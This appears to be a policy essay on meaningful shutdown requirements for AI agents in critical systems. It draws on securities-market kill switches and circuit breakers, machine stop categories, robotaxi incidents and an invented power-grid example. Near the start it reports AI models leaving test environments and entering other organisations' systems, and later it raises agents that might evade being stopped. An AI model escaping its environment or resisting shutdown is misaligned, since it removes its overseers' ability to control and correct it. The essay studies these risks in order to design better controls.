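# What a meaningful shutdown requirement looks like for AI embedded in critical systems

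## What a shutdown requirement is and what markets have already tried

A shutdown requirement is a rule that someone must be able to stop an automated system in a stated way. It may appear in a law, a contract or a company's own procedures. Refineries and chemical plants have long worked with such rules. Their safety systems halt a process when instruments detect a hazardous condition. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026), a guide for policymakers, cites these plants as an example of where emergency shutdown is already widespread and standardised.

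Securities markets have had shutdown rules for decades. These rules are worth studying because software already does much of the trading, faster than any person can follow, and because regulators have documented what happened when the controls failed. AI in critical systems is a newer problem. A critical system is one whose failure endangers life or an essential service such as power, transport, health care or payments.

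Shutdown requirements became an urgent question in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their AI models had left test environments and entered other organisations' systems, including those of the model-hosting platform Hugging Face (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). Legislators responded with kill-switch bills. Two members of the US House proposed one of these, the AI Kill Switch Act, within days of OpenAI's disclosure (Rozen, 2026, *AI ‘kill switch’ bill floated by US House lawmakers*).

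### How an AI agent acts, and where agents are at work

An AI agent is an AI model connected to tools and permissions that let it take actions. The model by itself only turns input into output. In an agent, that output is a proposed step in a form that the surrounding software can read. The software carries out the step, using whatever accounts and keys the operator has given it, and returns the result to the model as new input. The model then proposes another step, and this repeats until the task is complete or something interrupts it.

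*Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Cyber Security Centre, 2026) describes this arrangement. Six national cybersecurity agencies from five countries issued this joint guidance in May 2026, partly for operators of critical infrastructure. The law firm Reed Smith's summary, *Interagency AI agent guidance*, lists the parts of each agent: a language model, a stream of inputs, tools, permissions, outside data sources, memory and a stream of outputs. Its examples of actions are mundane, such as editing files and filling in forms.

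Suppose a power company uses an agent to schedule repair crews. The model receives the morning's fault reports and outputs an instruction to move one crew to a different substation. The surrounding software logs in to the roster with the agent's account, makes the change and returns a confirmation. The model then outputs a message to the crew. An operator could interrupt this sequence by stopping the model, stopping the software around it, cancelling the agent's account, or having the roster system refuse the change. None of these would bring back a crew that had already set off.

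It is hard to establish how many agents of this kind already run inside critical systems. MeriTalk's *CISA Offers Guide for Careful Agentic AI Adoption*, a news report on the May guidance, describes agentic AI as increasingly common in critical infrastructure and defence, but the named cases are more modest. *NextEra, Santee Cooper Point to Real Dollar Savings From AI Deployments* (Larson, 2026) describes two US power companies that use AI for forecasting and for dispatch, the choice of which plants run and when. The reported savings are $20 million from better dispatch and up to $100,000 an hour from better forecasts. *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI* (Wilden, 2026) reports that other utilities use AI to forecast demand and to decide which equipment to repair first. According to *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden* (Larson, 2026), the US energy department is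 also funding tools that would help manage grid operations and support operators in real time, though funding does not mean the tools are in use in control rooms.

Forecasting and dispatch optimisation do not need an agent. If a human dispatcher must approve a model's schedule, the schedule is advice, and stopping the model means going without that advice. But the model is in effect running the plants if software sends them the schedule directly. Both arrangements can be called "AI for dispatch", so anyone writing a shutdown requirement for a utility has to find out which one it uses.

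### How an order reaches an exchange

An automated order takes a shorter and more regular path than an agent's action. At a trading firm, one algorithm decides what to buy or sell, and another turns that decision into orders and sends them, sometimes to several exchanges. Only members can trade directly on an exchange, so other firms trade through a broker that is a member. Their orders carry the broker's identifying code, and the broker is legally responsible for all trading under it. At the exchange, a computer tries to match each order with an opposite one. If it finds no match, the order may wait in the order book, where the sender can still cancel it. A completed trade is a contract with someone else, and cancelling orders does not undo it.

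There are therefore three places to intervene. The trading firm can switch off its algorithm or withdraw its waiting orders. The broker can refuse to pass on a client's orders. The exchange can cancel orders that have already arrived. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584* (2017) requires exchanges to be able to cancel orders when a member asks for help because it is technically unable to delete its own, when the order book contains erroneous duplicates, or when the exchange or a regulator has ordered a suspension.

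The broker's checkpoint has not always existed in practice. Under direct market access, a client's orders pass through the broker's systems on their way to the exchange. Under sponsored access, they go straight to the exchange, still carrying the broker's code. Some brokers that offered sponsored access applied no checks before the orders arrived, which the industry called "naked" access, and some took the client's word that it had suitable controls. Such a broker might not know what trading was going on in its name and would have no way to stop it.

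The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) illustrated the danger when it adopted a rule against the practice. *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010) describes a hypothetical faulty algorithm that repeats an order 1,000 times a second, each for 300 shares at $20. If the firm took two minutes to notice, the algorithm would have sent 120,000 orders worth $720 million.

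### Kill switches, circuit breakers and price limits

Market rules use several controls that public debate about AI tends to treat as one. The narrowest is a price limit on a single order. Software rejects an order before it reaches the market if its price is outside a permitted range. The algorithm that produced the order keeps running, and its next order may go through.

A kill switch stops a single firm's or operator's automated system. The EU's trading rules use the term "kill functionality" for a firm's ability to cancel its unfilled orders in an emergency. A circuit breaker halts trading for everyone, in one security or a whole market, when prices move by a set amount. It operates even if nobody has identified which firm, if any, is at fault.

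Each control misses cases that another would catch. A price limit doesn't stop an algorithm that sends thousands of unwanted orders at ordinary prices, so the firm also needs volume limits or a kill switch. A kill switch is little use when many firms' algorithms are working as designed and all of them are selling. On May 6, 2010, US markets fell more than 5% within minutes and recovered shortly afterwards. A circuit breaker can interrupt a fall like that even when no single firm is at fault, but it also stops harmless trading.

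The same distinctions apply to AI, though people do not use the same terms for them. A control system that will not open a valve beyond a safe setting resembles a price limit because it blocks one command and leaves the agent running. Switching off one hospital's scheduling agent resembles a firm's kill switch. Shutting down a widely used model for all its customers at once is closer to a circuit breaker, though most people would call it a kill switch. Feldgoise and colleagues note that an operator can disconnect a single chip or an entire data centre, and that the collateral damage grows with the scope of the action.

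### The two main rule sets for trading firms

In the United States, the main rule for firms is SEC Rule 15c3-5, the market access rule, which the SEC adopted in November 2010 and brokers had to follow from July 2011. It works mainly by blocking orders before they reach an exchange. A broker with access to an exchange must check orders and stop any that would exceed pre-set credit or capital limits or that appear erroneous. With narrow exceptions, these controls must be under the broker's "direct and exclusive control". The broker must review them at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify each year that they comply. The EU counterpart, *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), usually called RTS 6, covers investment firms that trade by algorithm. It also requires checks on price, value and volume before an order goes out, but it is more explicit about stopping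 trading. A firm must be able to cancel immediately any or all of its unexecuted orders on any or all trading venues. A separate control must disable a trading system after a set number of repeated executions, until a designated member of staff turns it back on. A broker that gives clients electronic access must be able to cut off their orders.

Neither set of rules guarantees good behaviour. The market access rule was already in force when Knight Capital, a US broker, lost more than $460 million through a software fault in August 2012. The SEC (2013) announced the first enforcement action under the rule as a result. Supervisors in both the US and Europe are still working on the problem. In February 2026, the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), which coordinates national regulators, issued a new briefing on supervising algorithmic trading (LexisNexis, *EU financial services*,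 2026).

### What makes a requirement meaningful

As a working definition, a shutdown requirement is meaningful if a named party can bring a specified system to a specified state within a specified time, and can demonstrate that ability. A rule that an AI system "must have an off switch" is less useful because it does not settle who may use the switch, which parts of the system it reaches, or how long shutdown may take.

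The market rules best satisfy the part of that definition that calls for a named party. The US rule puts the broker with market access in charge of the controls, and SEC staff guidance, *Responses to Frequently Asked Questions Concerning Risk Management Controls* (2014), adds that the broker must be able to monitor them directly and adjust them in real time. A broker may use tools built by an exchange or a vendor, but it must investigate whether they work and cannot rely on the supplier's assurances. Some firms fall short of this in practice. FINRA, the US brokerage industry's self-regulator, reports in its *Market Access Rule* that some firms let an exchange or other trading system set the financial limits on their orders without the firm's involvement.

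RTS 6 specifies both the system to be stopped and the state it must end in. The kill functionality covers unexecuted orders, including those from individual traders, trading desks and clients, and must leave them cancelled. The firm must also be able to identify which algorithm and which trader, desk or client is responsible for each order it has sent, so that it can cancel the orders of one faulty algorithm without cancelling everything.

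RTS 6 requires firms to be able to cancel orders "immediately", which gives an auditor nothing to measure. It sets a five-second limit for generating an alert after a suspicious event, but the action that follows need only come "as soon as possible". A firm could therefore meet the five-second limit every time and still lose minutes while staff decide what to do.

Both regimes require written procedures and an annual review to show that the stop works. RTS 6 also requires stress tests of the controls, including the kill functionality, at twice the highest message and trading volumes of the previous six months.

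ESMA's *Kill functionality* (2017) says that a firm does not need one button that cancels all orders in all asset classes. To meet the definition, a firm with several trading systems may use a combination of switches and procedures, provided that a single decision can result in the immediate withdrawal of all orders or any subset of them. This seems the right test for AI too, since an operator may have to stop a model, cancel its accounts and call a supplier, and one decision should set all of that in motion.

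### How far the market comparison holds

AI agents most resemble trading algorithms in the way their errors grow. SEC staff observed in their 2014 guidance that mistakes in automated processes can compound rapidly, and that one firm's error can spread to others because so many participants are linked across so many venues. Regulators would call this a cascade, meaning harm that spreads because other systems depended on, or reacted to, the one that failed. AI agents that exchange work with each other, or with another company's agents, present the same hazard. An agent usually takes longer to complete a step than a trading algorithm takes to handle an order, but it can still complete many steps before a person has read the first warning.

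Markets have also had to divide responsibility among several companies. An order may involve a trading firm, a software vendor, a broker and an exchange, just as an AI agent's action may involve a model developer, a cloud provider, the company that deployed the agent and the owner of the system it acts on. Feldgoise and colleagues call whoever has technical control of a particular stop the "intervention owner", and point out that this may be neither the developer nor the owner of the technology. The EU addressed this in trading by requiring brokers to run their own checks on client orders, separate from any the clients run.

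The comparison is weakest on gateways. Every order for an exchange must go to that exchange in a standard format, with a price and a quantity that software can test. An agent may act through email, a web browser, a database and a piece of industrial equipment, and these share no common format that would let software tell harmful actions from harmless ones. Scribner (2026) writes in *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* that powerful AI runs across multiple computers and there is "no single plug to pull". If an agent has left its intended environment without its operator's knowledge, stopping it may take several broad interventions by different owners, who would first have to find one another.

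Records are another weak point. Cancelling one algorithm's orders requires knowing which orders it placed. An expert told Wilden that most utilities would be unable to reconstruct what an AI system had read and done, or why. Such a utility could switch its AI off but would struggle to identify which of the current settings the AI had chosen.

AI may also be harder to stop than a faulty trading algorithm, which keeps sending orders through the same connection until someone cuts it. Scribner reports that researchers do not yet know whether people could stop an AI system designed to evade them. An exchange can also close for an hour at a mostly financial cost, but a hospital or a power grid has to keep running while its AI is off.

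Still, regulators helped create the gateways in securities markets. Some orders used to reach US exchanges without any broker checking them, until the SEC's market access rule required a check. An operator of critical infrastructure could similarly allow an agent to act only through a few interfaces that the operator controls and records. That agent would be much more like a trading algorithm than an agent with a browser and a general-purpose login would be, so the market rules would be a better guide to stopping it.

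## Deciding what must stop and what counts as stopped

Whoever writes a shutdown requirement has to define "stop" first, or the operator can pick the easiest meaning. Stopping an AI agent can mean that the agent takes no new actions, the operator cancels actions already sent but not completed, the agent loses its permissions, people take over its work, or someone reverses what it did.

### Five meanings of "stop"

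When an agent takes no new actions, its model may still be running, but the surrounding software no longer carries out the actions it proposes. Instructions the agent sent earlier remain in effect. A payment may be waiting for a bank's overnight run, or a machine may hold a command that it will execute in ten minutes.

Cancelling this unfinished work is a separate job because the work sits in other systems, often at other companies. The operator needs a record of what the agent sent, a way to find out which items are still pending, and the right to withdraw them. The operator also has to withdraw them in time, since a payment can't be cancelled once the bank has made it.

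When an agent's permissions are withdrawn, the receiving systems accept nothing more from it. This works even if the agent's software fails to respond to a halt command or a second copy of the agent is running. The European Commission's trading rules give brokers a comparable power over their clients' orders.

An agent that loses its permissions may leave a job half done. A scheduling agent, for example, might have taken a repair crew off one site without sending a replacement. The job is handed over only when a person has accepted it and has the information to complete it, so an alert that nobody has read is not enough.

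Reversal is the most demanding meaning of "stopped", and the party that wants it often can't carry it out. The European Commission requires exchanges to be able to cancel or revoke completed transactions when their own volatility controls or trading functions malfunction. That provision doesn't cover a trading firm whose algorithm bought the wrong shares. The firm would ordinarily have to sell them at whatever price it could get. Many of an agent's actions can't be reversed at all, such as sending an email that someone has since read.

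An operator does not have to follow these steps in a fixed order. If an agent is sending harmful commands, the operator may withdraw its permissions first. But if the agent's pending commands can be cancelled only through its own account, closing that account would leave the commands in place with nobody able to delete them. Exchanges avoid this problem because they can cancel a member's orders themselves when the member cannot.

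### Article 12 as a model of precise scope

The EU's RTS 6 defines one of these meanings exactly. Article 12, on kill functionality, requires a firm to be able to cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders at any or all connected venues, and to trace each order to its source.

Article 12 does not cover open positions, meaning what the firm already owns or owes from completed trades. Suppose a faulty algorithm has bought 50,000 shares and has orders waiting for another 200,000. The kill switch cancels the waiting orders, but the firm still owns the 50,000 shares and loses money if their price falls. Cancelling the waiting orders also does not by itself prevent the algorithm from sending new ones, which is why RTS 6 has separate controls for disabling a trading system.

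The omission looks deliberate. In the recitals to RTS 6, the European Commission explains that different risks need different controls, and it assigns market and credit risks to post-trade controls. There is also a practical reason to keep the two apart, since selling 50,000 shares at once could push the price down, and the seller would be a firm whose systems had just failed. Even for cancelling orders, ESMA recommends that firms with a single top-level button have "adequate and gradual procedures" to limit the risk of disorderly markets.

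A clause for AI agents could follow the same pattern. It might require the operator to be able to immediately cancel any or all instructions an agent has sent that have not yet been carried out, on any or all systems the agent can reach. The operator would also have to know which agent, task and responsible person were behind each instruction. Settings the agent has already changed are the equivalent of open positions. Cancelling pending instructions does not reverse those changes, so the requirement has to separately make someone responsible for them.

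The words "any or all" are useful because nobody can know in advance how much will have to stop. Feldgoise and colleagues advise looking for the least disruptive intervention, or combination of interventions, that will halt the incident. If the incident involves a malicious customer of a commercial model, that might mean blocking only that customer's access. An operator whose only control stops everything will hesitate to use it on a small problem.

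### Safe states and stop categories

Cancelling every pending instruction does not necessarily make the equipment safe, so engineers specify a safe state, the condition in which a stopped system does least harm. That state may not be "off". For example, a crane that has lost power must still hold up its load.

Machine builders have a standard vocabulary for getting to a safe state. IEC 60204-1, the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three stop categories, which Universal Robots' *Stop Categories* summarises for the company's robot arms:

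- **Category 0** removes power immediately.
- **Category 1** brings the machine to rest in an orderly way and then removes power.
- **Category 2** brings the machine to rest and leaves the power on.

A category 1 stop may be safer than a category 0 stop because it can use the motors to slow the machine, which may then come to rest sooner. Category 0, which engineers call an uncontrolled stop, cuts the power, but a heavy machine keeps moving without it, and Schneider Electric warns users to keep people out of the area while it coasts down. The standard leaves the choice to the designer, and Schneider Electric explains that it depends on a risk assessment and on what the machine has to do.

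Category 2 is different because the machine can move again as soon as it receives a command. *Stop Category*, a reference page from the sensor manufacturer wenglor, rules it out for shutdown when there is danger and reserves it for changing operating modes. The drive manufacturer Kollmorgen adds, more generally, that a stop must take priority over a start and that resetting the stop must not create a hazard.

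In all three categories, "power" means power to the actuators, the parts that produce movement. The computer that controls them can stay on. An AI agent's closest equivalent to actuator power is its permission to act on other systems. By analogy, a category 0 stop withdraws the agent's permissions at once, even if its task is unfinished. A category 1 stop brings the current task to a safe point, then withdraws them. A category 2 stop pauses the agent but leaves its permissions in place, so a "pause" button that does only this should not count as an emergency stop.

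A category 1 stop also has a weakness, because the fault may lie in whatever controls the machine while it comes to rest.

### A harmful manoeuvre after a collision

For driverless cars, the equivalent of a safe state is the minimal risk condition. The Texas Legislature's *Bill Analysis* for the state's law on automated vehicles defines it as a "stable and stopped condition" that reduces the risk of a collision when a trip cannot or should not continue. Companies that want to run driverless vehicles commercially in Texas must acknowledge in writing that the vehicles can reach this condition, according to TxDMV's *Automated Vehicles Regulatory Program*. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, points out that despite its name, the condition need not be the least risky option available.

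Koopman, a vehicle safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, was analysing a crash in San Francisco on October 2, 2023. A human driver hit a woman who was crossing the street and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car braked, hit her at 18.6 mph and ran over her. It came to rest 1.78 seconds after the impact, with the woman underneath. About a twentieth of a second later it moved off again and dragged her some 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph.

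The second movement was a safety manoeuvre. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), filed with the federal road safety regulator, explains that after a collision the software either kept the car stationary or pulled it over out of traffic, depending on the type of impact. In this case it wrongly classified the impact as a side collision and pulled over. The woman survived, but California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) concluded that the manoeuvre had probably made her injuries worse, as the Anchorage Daily News (2023) reported.

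The engineering consultancy Exponent, which investigated the crash for the company, found that the car decided to move because its software was wrong about where the woman was, which part of the car had hit her, and where the car itself was (Carrier Management, 2024). Pulling over could only have been safe if the car had an accurate picture of its surroundings, and a collision is when that picture is least reliable. The car finally stopped because its software detected a wheel slipping. Otherwise, it might have continued for up to 100 feet.

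Staff at a remote assistance centre connected to the car within five seconds of the impact, but it was already pulling over. Koopman argues that waiting briefly for their help would have been justified, even though moving a car out of traffic quickly is normally desirable. Koopman also suggests that Cruise might have designed the car to move at once because the company had faced heavy criticism over earlier incidents in which its stopped cars blocked traffic.

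Cruise recalled the software in 950 vehicles. The company estimated that a similar collision, with a risk of serious injury, could recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Cruise reported that the corrected software would have kept the car where it was.

### When a whole fleet stands still

Two years later, robotaxis caused trouble by staying put. On December 20, 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark. Waymo programs its robotaxis to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but a car sometimes requests confirmation from remote staff before it proceeds. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that a spike in these requests created a backlog. Cars stood in the road while they waited for answers.

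The San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA) puts the number of stalled robotaxis at more than 1,500, which may be too high. *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026) reports that city officials cited Waymo data showing nearly 1,600 stoppages of at least two minutes. One car could account for several of those stoppages. People had to retrieve vehicles manually at least 63 times. At least three Waymo cars hindered emergency services, delaying an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, one of them the substation fire that had caused the blackout. A Waymo representative told the state utilities commission that stalled cars had obstructed first responders in a "small number of instances", according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026).

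It is reasonable for a single car to stop and ask for help when its software is uncertain. Koopman told Fortune (2025) that companies generally program driverless cars to do this, and that the blackout looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software. The cars shared a limited number of remote staff, so each new request could lengthen the wait for the others. The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, also noticed robotaxis blocking other robotaxis, so staff may have to move cars in a particular order to clear a jam. Smith recommends managing the cars as one system, and wants the definition of a minimal risk condition to include a minimum standard. A car that simply pauses in an active lane, where a human driver would not, should not meet that standard.

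The safe state for passengers may also differ from the safe state for the vehicle. In Wuhan, China, at least 100 robotaxis run by the technology company Baidu stopped in the road after what police called a "system failure" (Reuters, 2026). Nobody was hurt and the doors opened, but some passengers hesitated to step out into heavy traffic, according to GDN Online.

Waymo's eventual shutdown in San Francisco was more orderly than the stalls. Mission Local (2025) reported that the company announced it was suspending service shortly after 7 p.m. It told the cars to pull over and park, then brought them back to depots in waves. This was close to a category 1 stop for a fleet, and the safe state depended on where the cars ended up as well as whether they were moving. Waymo has since told city officials that it can send instructions to the whole fleet in a regional outage, so that cars at dark intersections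 no longer need to contact remote staff.

A safe state that uses power lasts only as long as the battery, so even a car that has stopped in an acceptable place cannot always stay there. Popa (2026) reported in *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4* that Waymo cars ran out of charge and blocked San Francisco traffic over the July 4 holiday that year.

One remedy is to run fewer machines before trouble arrives. Waymo tracked the storm that flooded Bay Area streets on November 18, 2026, and reduced its fleet before pausing service, according to The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026* (2026). One car still blocked a flooded intersection, and the water disabled another. That was far less disruption than in the blackout, but the two events are too different to show how much the smaller fleet helped.

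California has begun to define a safe state for driverless fleets in its rules. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) announced that local emergency officials may declare a zone off limits to driverless vehicles. The company must direct its fleet to leave within two minutes of receiving the message, so a car that stops inside the zone does not comply. But the Cruise crash shows that a car must not drive off with a person underneath it. A requirement for robotaxis therefore needs at least two safe states, staying stopped and leaving the area, and a reliable way to tell which one applies.

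### An invented example: switching a regional power network

The same questions arise for an AI agent that operates infrastructure. A hypothetical company, for example, runs a regional power network with 40 substations and uses an agent to prepare and send switching instructions. These commands open and close switches to route electricity around the network or disconnect a line for repair.

Each morning, engineers in the control room approve a list of jobs. The agent turns each job into a sequence of steps and sends them one at a time through the company's control system. It checks the reported position of each switch before sending the next step. The engineers can operate the same switches themselves. Separate protection devices, which the agent cannot access, disconnect a line automatically when it develops a fault.

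Suppose a town normally receives power over two lines, North and South, and North needs repair. The agent first makes sure South can carry the town's whole demand. It then opens the switch at the town end of North, and then the switch at the far end. Once both are open, a crew checks that the line is dead, connects it to the ground as a precaution and starts work.

If the company stops the agent after the first switch has opened but before the second has, the town still has power and North is still live from the far end. The network may be stable, but it is not in the state the crew is waiting for, and the crew could not learn that from a message saying "the agent has stopped."

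The company therefore marks hold points in every sequence. A hold point is a step after which the network can wait safely, with customers supplied, no equipment overloaded and no crew relying on a step that has not happened. The table shows what each meaning of "stop" would involve.

| Meaning of "stop" | What the company does | Safe state |
|---|---|---|
| No new actions | The control system accepts no further steps from the agent. | Every sequence is at a hold point. Engineers complete the steps needed to bring any others there. |
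| Cancel pending actions | The control system deletes instructions that substations have received but not carried out. | No instruction from the agent is pending, and engineers have confirmed the position of every switch involved. |
| Withdraw permissions | The company closes the agent's account on the control system. | Only engineers can send switching instructions, and the protection devices still work. |
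| Hand over to people | A named engineer takes charge of each unfinished sequence. | The engineer has accepted the job and knows the switch positions and where crews are working. |
| Reverse what was done | Engineers change switches back one at a time, after checking each change. | Customers have power and every line under repair stays dead, even if some switches remain in their new positions. |

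Reversal is the most dangerous entry in the table. If the agent disconnected North an hour ago, a crew may now be working on it, and restoring the earlier switch positions would send power towards them. An automatic "undo" would repeat Cruise's mistake of acting without first establishing where people are. The requirement should prohibit automatic reversal here and leave each reversal to an engineer who has spoken to the crew.

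How the company brings a sequence to a hold point depends on why it is stopping the agent. If the agent is working properly and the company only wants to replace it, the agent can continue to the next hold point before losing its account. If engineers suspect the agent's instructions, they should close its account at once and finish the last few steps themselves. That would be a category 0 stop for the agent and a category 1 stop for the network.

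The company also has to plan for stopping all of the agent's work at once. Suppose 12 sequences are under way, three engineers are on duty, and each sequence takes one engineer ten minutes to take over. The engineers would need 40 minutes for all 12, and the last three sequences would wait half an hour before anyone started on them, much as Waymo's cars waited for remote staff. By then, evening demand might exceed what South can carry alone, so a hold point that was safe at 5:00 might not be safe at 5:30. The company could limit how many sequences the agent runs at once, or have engineers start with those that cannot wait. In either case, each hold point needs a time limit as well as a list of switch positions.

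## Choosing what sets off the stop

In the power company example, engineers close the agent's account if they suspect its instructions. The shutdown requirement still has to specify what should make them suspicious, or what should close the account without waiting for them. This trigger is an observable condition that starts a stop, either automatically or by alerting a person. Its designer has to choose a signal and a threshold, whether software or a person acts on them, and whether the response comes in one step or several. Stock exchanges have made all of these decisions in public and have reversed some of them.

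### The US market-wide breaker

The US market-wide circuit breaker watches the S&P 500, an index of the share prices of about 500 large companies. It compares the index with its value at the previous day's close and has three thresholds, at falls of 7%, 13% and 20%. Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens on OpenAI revenue worries* (2026) gives a closing value of 7,297.07 for Friday, December 4, 2026. The levels for the following Monday were therefore:

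| Fall | S&P 500 level | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| 7% | 6,786.28 | Trading halts for 15 minutes, unless it is 3:25 p.m. or later. |
| 13% | 6,348.45 | Trading halts for another 15 minutes, unless it is 3:25 p.m. or later. |
| 20% | 5,837.66 | Trading ends for the day, whatever the time. |

The first two thresholds can each halt trading only once a day. If the index fell to 6,780, recovered after the halt and fell to 6,780 again, trading would continue.

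Software does nearly all of this, according to the *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021), written by a group that the exchanges and FINRA set up at the SEC's request. A central data processor calculates the three levels before the market opens and receives a new index value every second. When the index crosses a level, the processor alerts the exchanges, which send out a halt message for every share, more than 9,000 in all. The futures exchange CME did not take this data feed. During the halts of March 2020, its staff halted trading manually after hearing the news on a conference call, about a minute late, and about 4,400 contracts traded during those delays.

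The group also considered other signals, including a futures contract and a fund that track the S&P 500. Its industry members preferred an index because one large order can briefly distort the price of a single product, which could halt the whole market by mistake. The group recommended a second, independent calculation of the index as a backup.

Both precautions make sense for AI. One odd event should not move the signal far, and the signal should not come from the system it is meant to stop. A power company that counts its agent's switching instructions should take the count from the control system's log, not from the agent's own reports.

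### How the thresholds went wrong

The first US circuit breaker, in 1988, measured falls in the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 companies, in points instead of percentages. A fall of 250 points halted trading for an hour. That was a 12% fall at the time, but 250 points became a smaller percentage as the Dow rose. In January 1997 the exchanges raised this threshold to 350 points, or about 5.4%, and a second, higher threshold to 550 points, or about 8.5%.

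By October 27, 1997, when the breaker first tripped, a 350-point drop in the Dow was only 4.54%. Trading halted at 2:36 p.m. and resumed at 3:06. The Dow then lost another 200 points in 24 minutes, which closed the market for the rest of the day. SEC staff later found that the Dow had fallen by at least 4.54% on 11 earlier days since 1945, and saw little evidence that the market had been running out of buyers.

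The exchanges switched to percentage thresholds of 10%, 20% and 30% in 1998. These proved too high in May 2010, when the Dow fell about 9% and rebounded without triggering a halt. The present thresholds date from 2012.

A fixed limit on an AI agent could become outdated, as the 350-point threshold did. A limit of 500 actions an hour might leave plenty of room in January but interrupt ordinary work in June, when twice as many staff are using the agent. Someone has to review the limit, or it has to adjust automatically to recent activity.

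### Price bands for a single share

The US rule for individual shares, called limit up-limit down, sets price limits that adjust automatically. According to Cboe, which runs several US exchanges, software averages the share's trades over the past five minutes to get a reference price, then sets a band around it. For a large company's share at $50, the band is 5% either way, so nobody can trade it below $47.50 or above $52.50. For most smaller companies' shares at that price, the band is 10%, from $45 to $55. The large company's band widens to 10% for the last 25 minutes of the day.

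Suppose someone mistakenly tries to sell a huge block of the large company's shares at any price. The band stops trades below $47.50. Trading continues if buyers take up the shares offered at that price. If the cheapest offer is still $47.50 after 15 seconds, trading pauses for five minutes and restarts with an auction. According to an SEC notice in the Federal Register (2024), the pauses accommodate "more fundamental price moves". The band blocks a momentary error, and if the selling pressure lasts, the pause gives traders time to respond to something that may be real.

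The rule leaves one case to the judgement of the share's main exchange. When the highest bid has dropped below the band while sellers are still asking for more, no trade is possible but the 15-second clock does not start. The exchange may then pause trading if activity looks abnormal.

A moving reference price changes whenever the five-minute average has moved by at least 1%. If the average slips to $49.40, the band moves down to between $46.93 and $51.87. A share could therefore lose 10% over an afternoon, a little at a time, without touching the edge of its band. The market-wide breaker does not have this problem, because it measures the whole fall since the previous close.

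An AI agent needs both a limit on sudden changes in its activity and a fixed ceiling. Suppose an agent normally sends 60 instructions an hour, and a trigger fires if the rate jumps by 50% from one hour to the next. A fault that increases the rate by 10% every hour would take it to about 129 after eight hours without setting off the trigger. A second trigger set at 120 instructions an hour would fire in the eighth hour.

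### Four days in China

China introduced a market-wide circuit breaker on January 4, 2016, and suspended it on January 7. It tracked the CSI 300, an index of the 300 largest shares in Shanghai and Shenzhen. According to BOFIT (2016), a research institute at the Bank of Finland, a 5% move in either direction halted trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% move ended trading for the day.

On Monday, January 4, share prices fell from the opening at 9:30 a.m. The 5% halt came at about 1:13 p.m., according to the CFA Institute's *China’s Circuit Breaker* (2016). Trading resumed 15 minutes later, and the fall reached 7% after seven more minutes. Bloomberg's *China's seven-minute selling frenzy that shook global markets* (2016) describes investors scrambling to sell before the full-day closure locked them in, with trading volumes at their highest of the day.

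The market fell faster on Thursday, with the index down 5% within the first 13 minutes (Stewart, 2016, *China ‘circuit breaker’ halts share trading*). After the 15-minute halt, the loss reached 7% in one minute, according to DW. The Inquirer's *Chinese stock markets suspended for day after shares fall 7%* reports that the market had closed by 9:58 a.m. The World Economic Forum's *What just happened to China’s stock markets?* (2016) reports 14 minutes of actual trading, the shortest trading day on record in China. The regulator suspended the circuit breaker that evening.

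Nobody knows how far prices would have fallen without the breaker, so the crash alone doesn't show that the breaker caused it. Chinese shares had already crashed once in mid-2015, and by the end of that Thursday Shanghai was down 12% for the year, so there were other reasons to sell. The speed of the second fall on both days is stronger evidence that the breaker added to the selling. Only two percentage points separated a short pause from a full-day closure, so anyone still holding shares after the first halt had good reason to expect the second. The US thresholds of 1997 had a similar flaw. The MWCB Working Group records the view that their closeness, and the prospect of closing for the day, may have added to the selling after the first halt.

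### The US halts of March 2020

The current US breaker has had one serious trial. As the Covid-19 pandemic spread, it tripped four times in eight trading days:

- **March 9**, at 9:34:13 a.m.
- **March 12**, at 9:35:44 a.m.
- **March 16**, at 9:30:01 a.m.
- **March 18**, at 12:56:17 p.m.

Each time, the index crossed only the 7% threshold. It fell further after every halt, to between 8.01% and 12.18% below the previous close, but never reached 13%.

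The MWCB Working Group concluded that the halts had worked as intended and appeared to have calmed the market without doing harm. After each halt ended, all S&P 500 shares were trading again within 15 minutes, and the second-to-second swings in quoted prices subsided quickly. But the group was made up of exchanges, with advisers from large trading and investment firms, so it was judging its own members' mechanism. It also compared the halt days with other days, which cannot show how the halt days would have gone without a halt.

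Outside researchers reached a similar but more qualified conclusion in *Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* They used difference-in-differences, which compares changes in an affected group with those in an unaffected one. They found that prices became more volatile just after trading resumed, and the gap between buying and selling prices widened. But trading volume also rose, particularly purchases of the shares that had fallen hardest.

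The halt on March 16 is the hardest to defend. It came one second after the opening, before most of the shares in the index had had their opening auction. The group considered preventing halts so early in the day but decided against it. According to MIT Sloan, Hui Chen, a finance professor at MIT, questioned whether the market needed such frequent pauses while it was absorbing a major real shock.

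### The magnet effect

Chen asked whether a circuit breaker can help cause the fall that trips it. In what economists call the magnet effect, traders who fear a halt rush to sell before it begins, and their selling drives the price down to the threshold.

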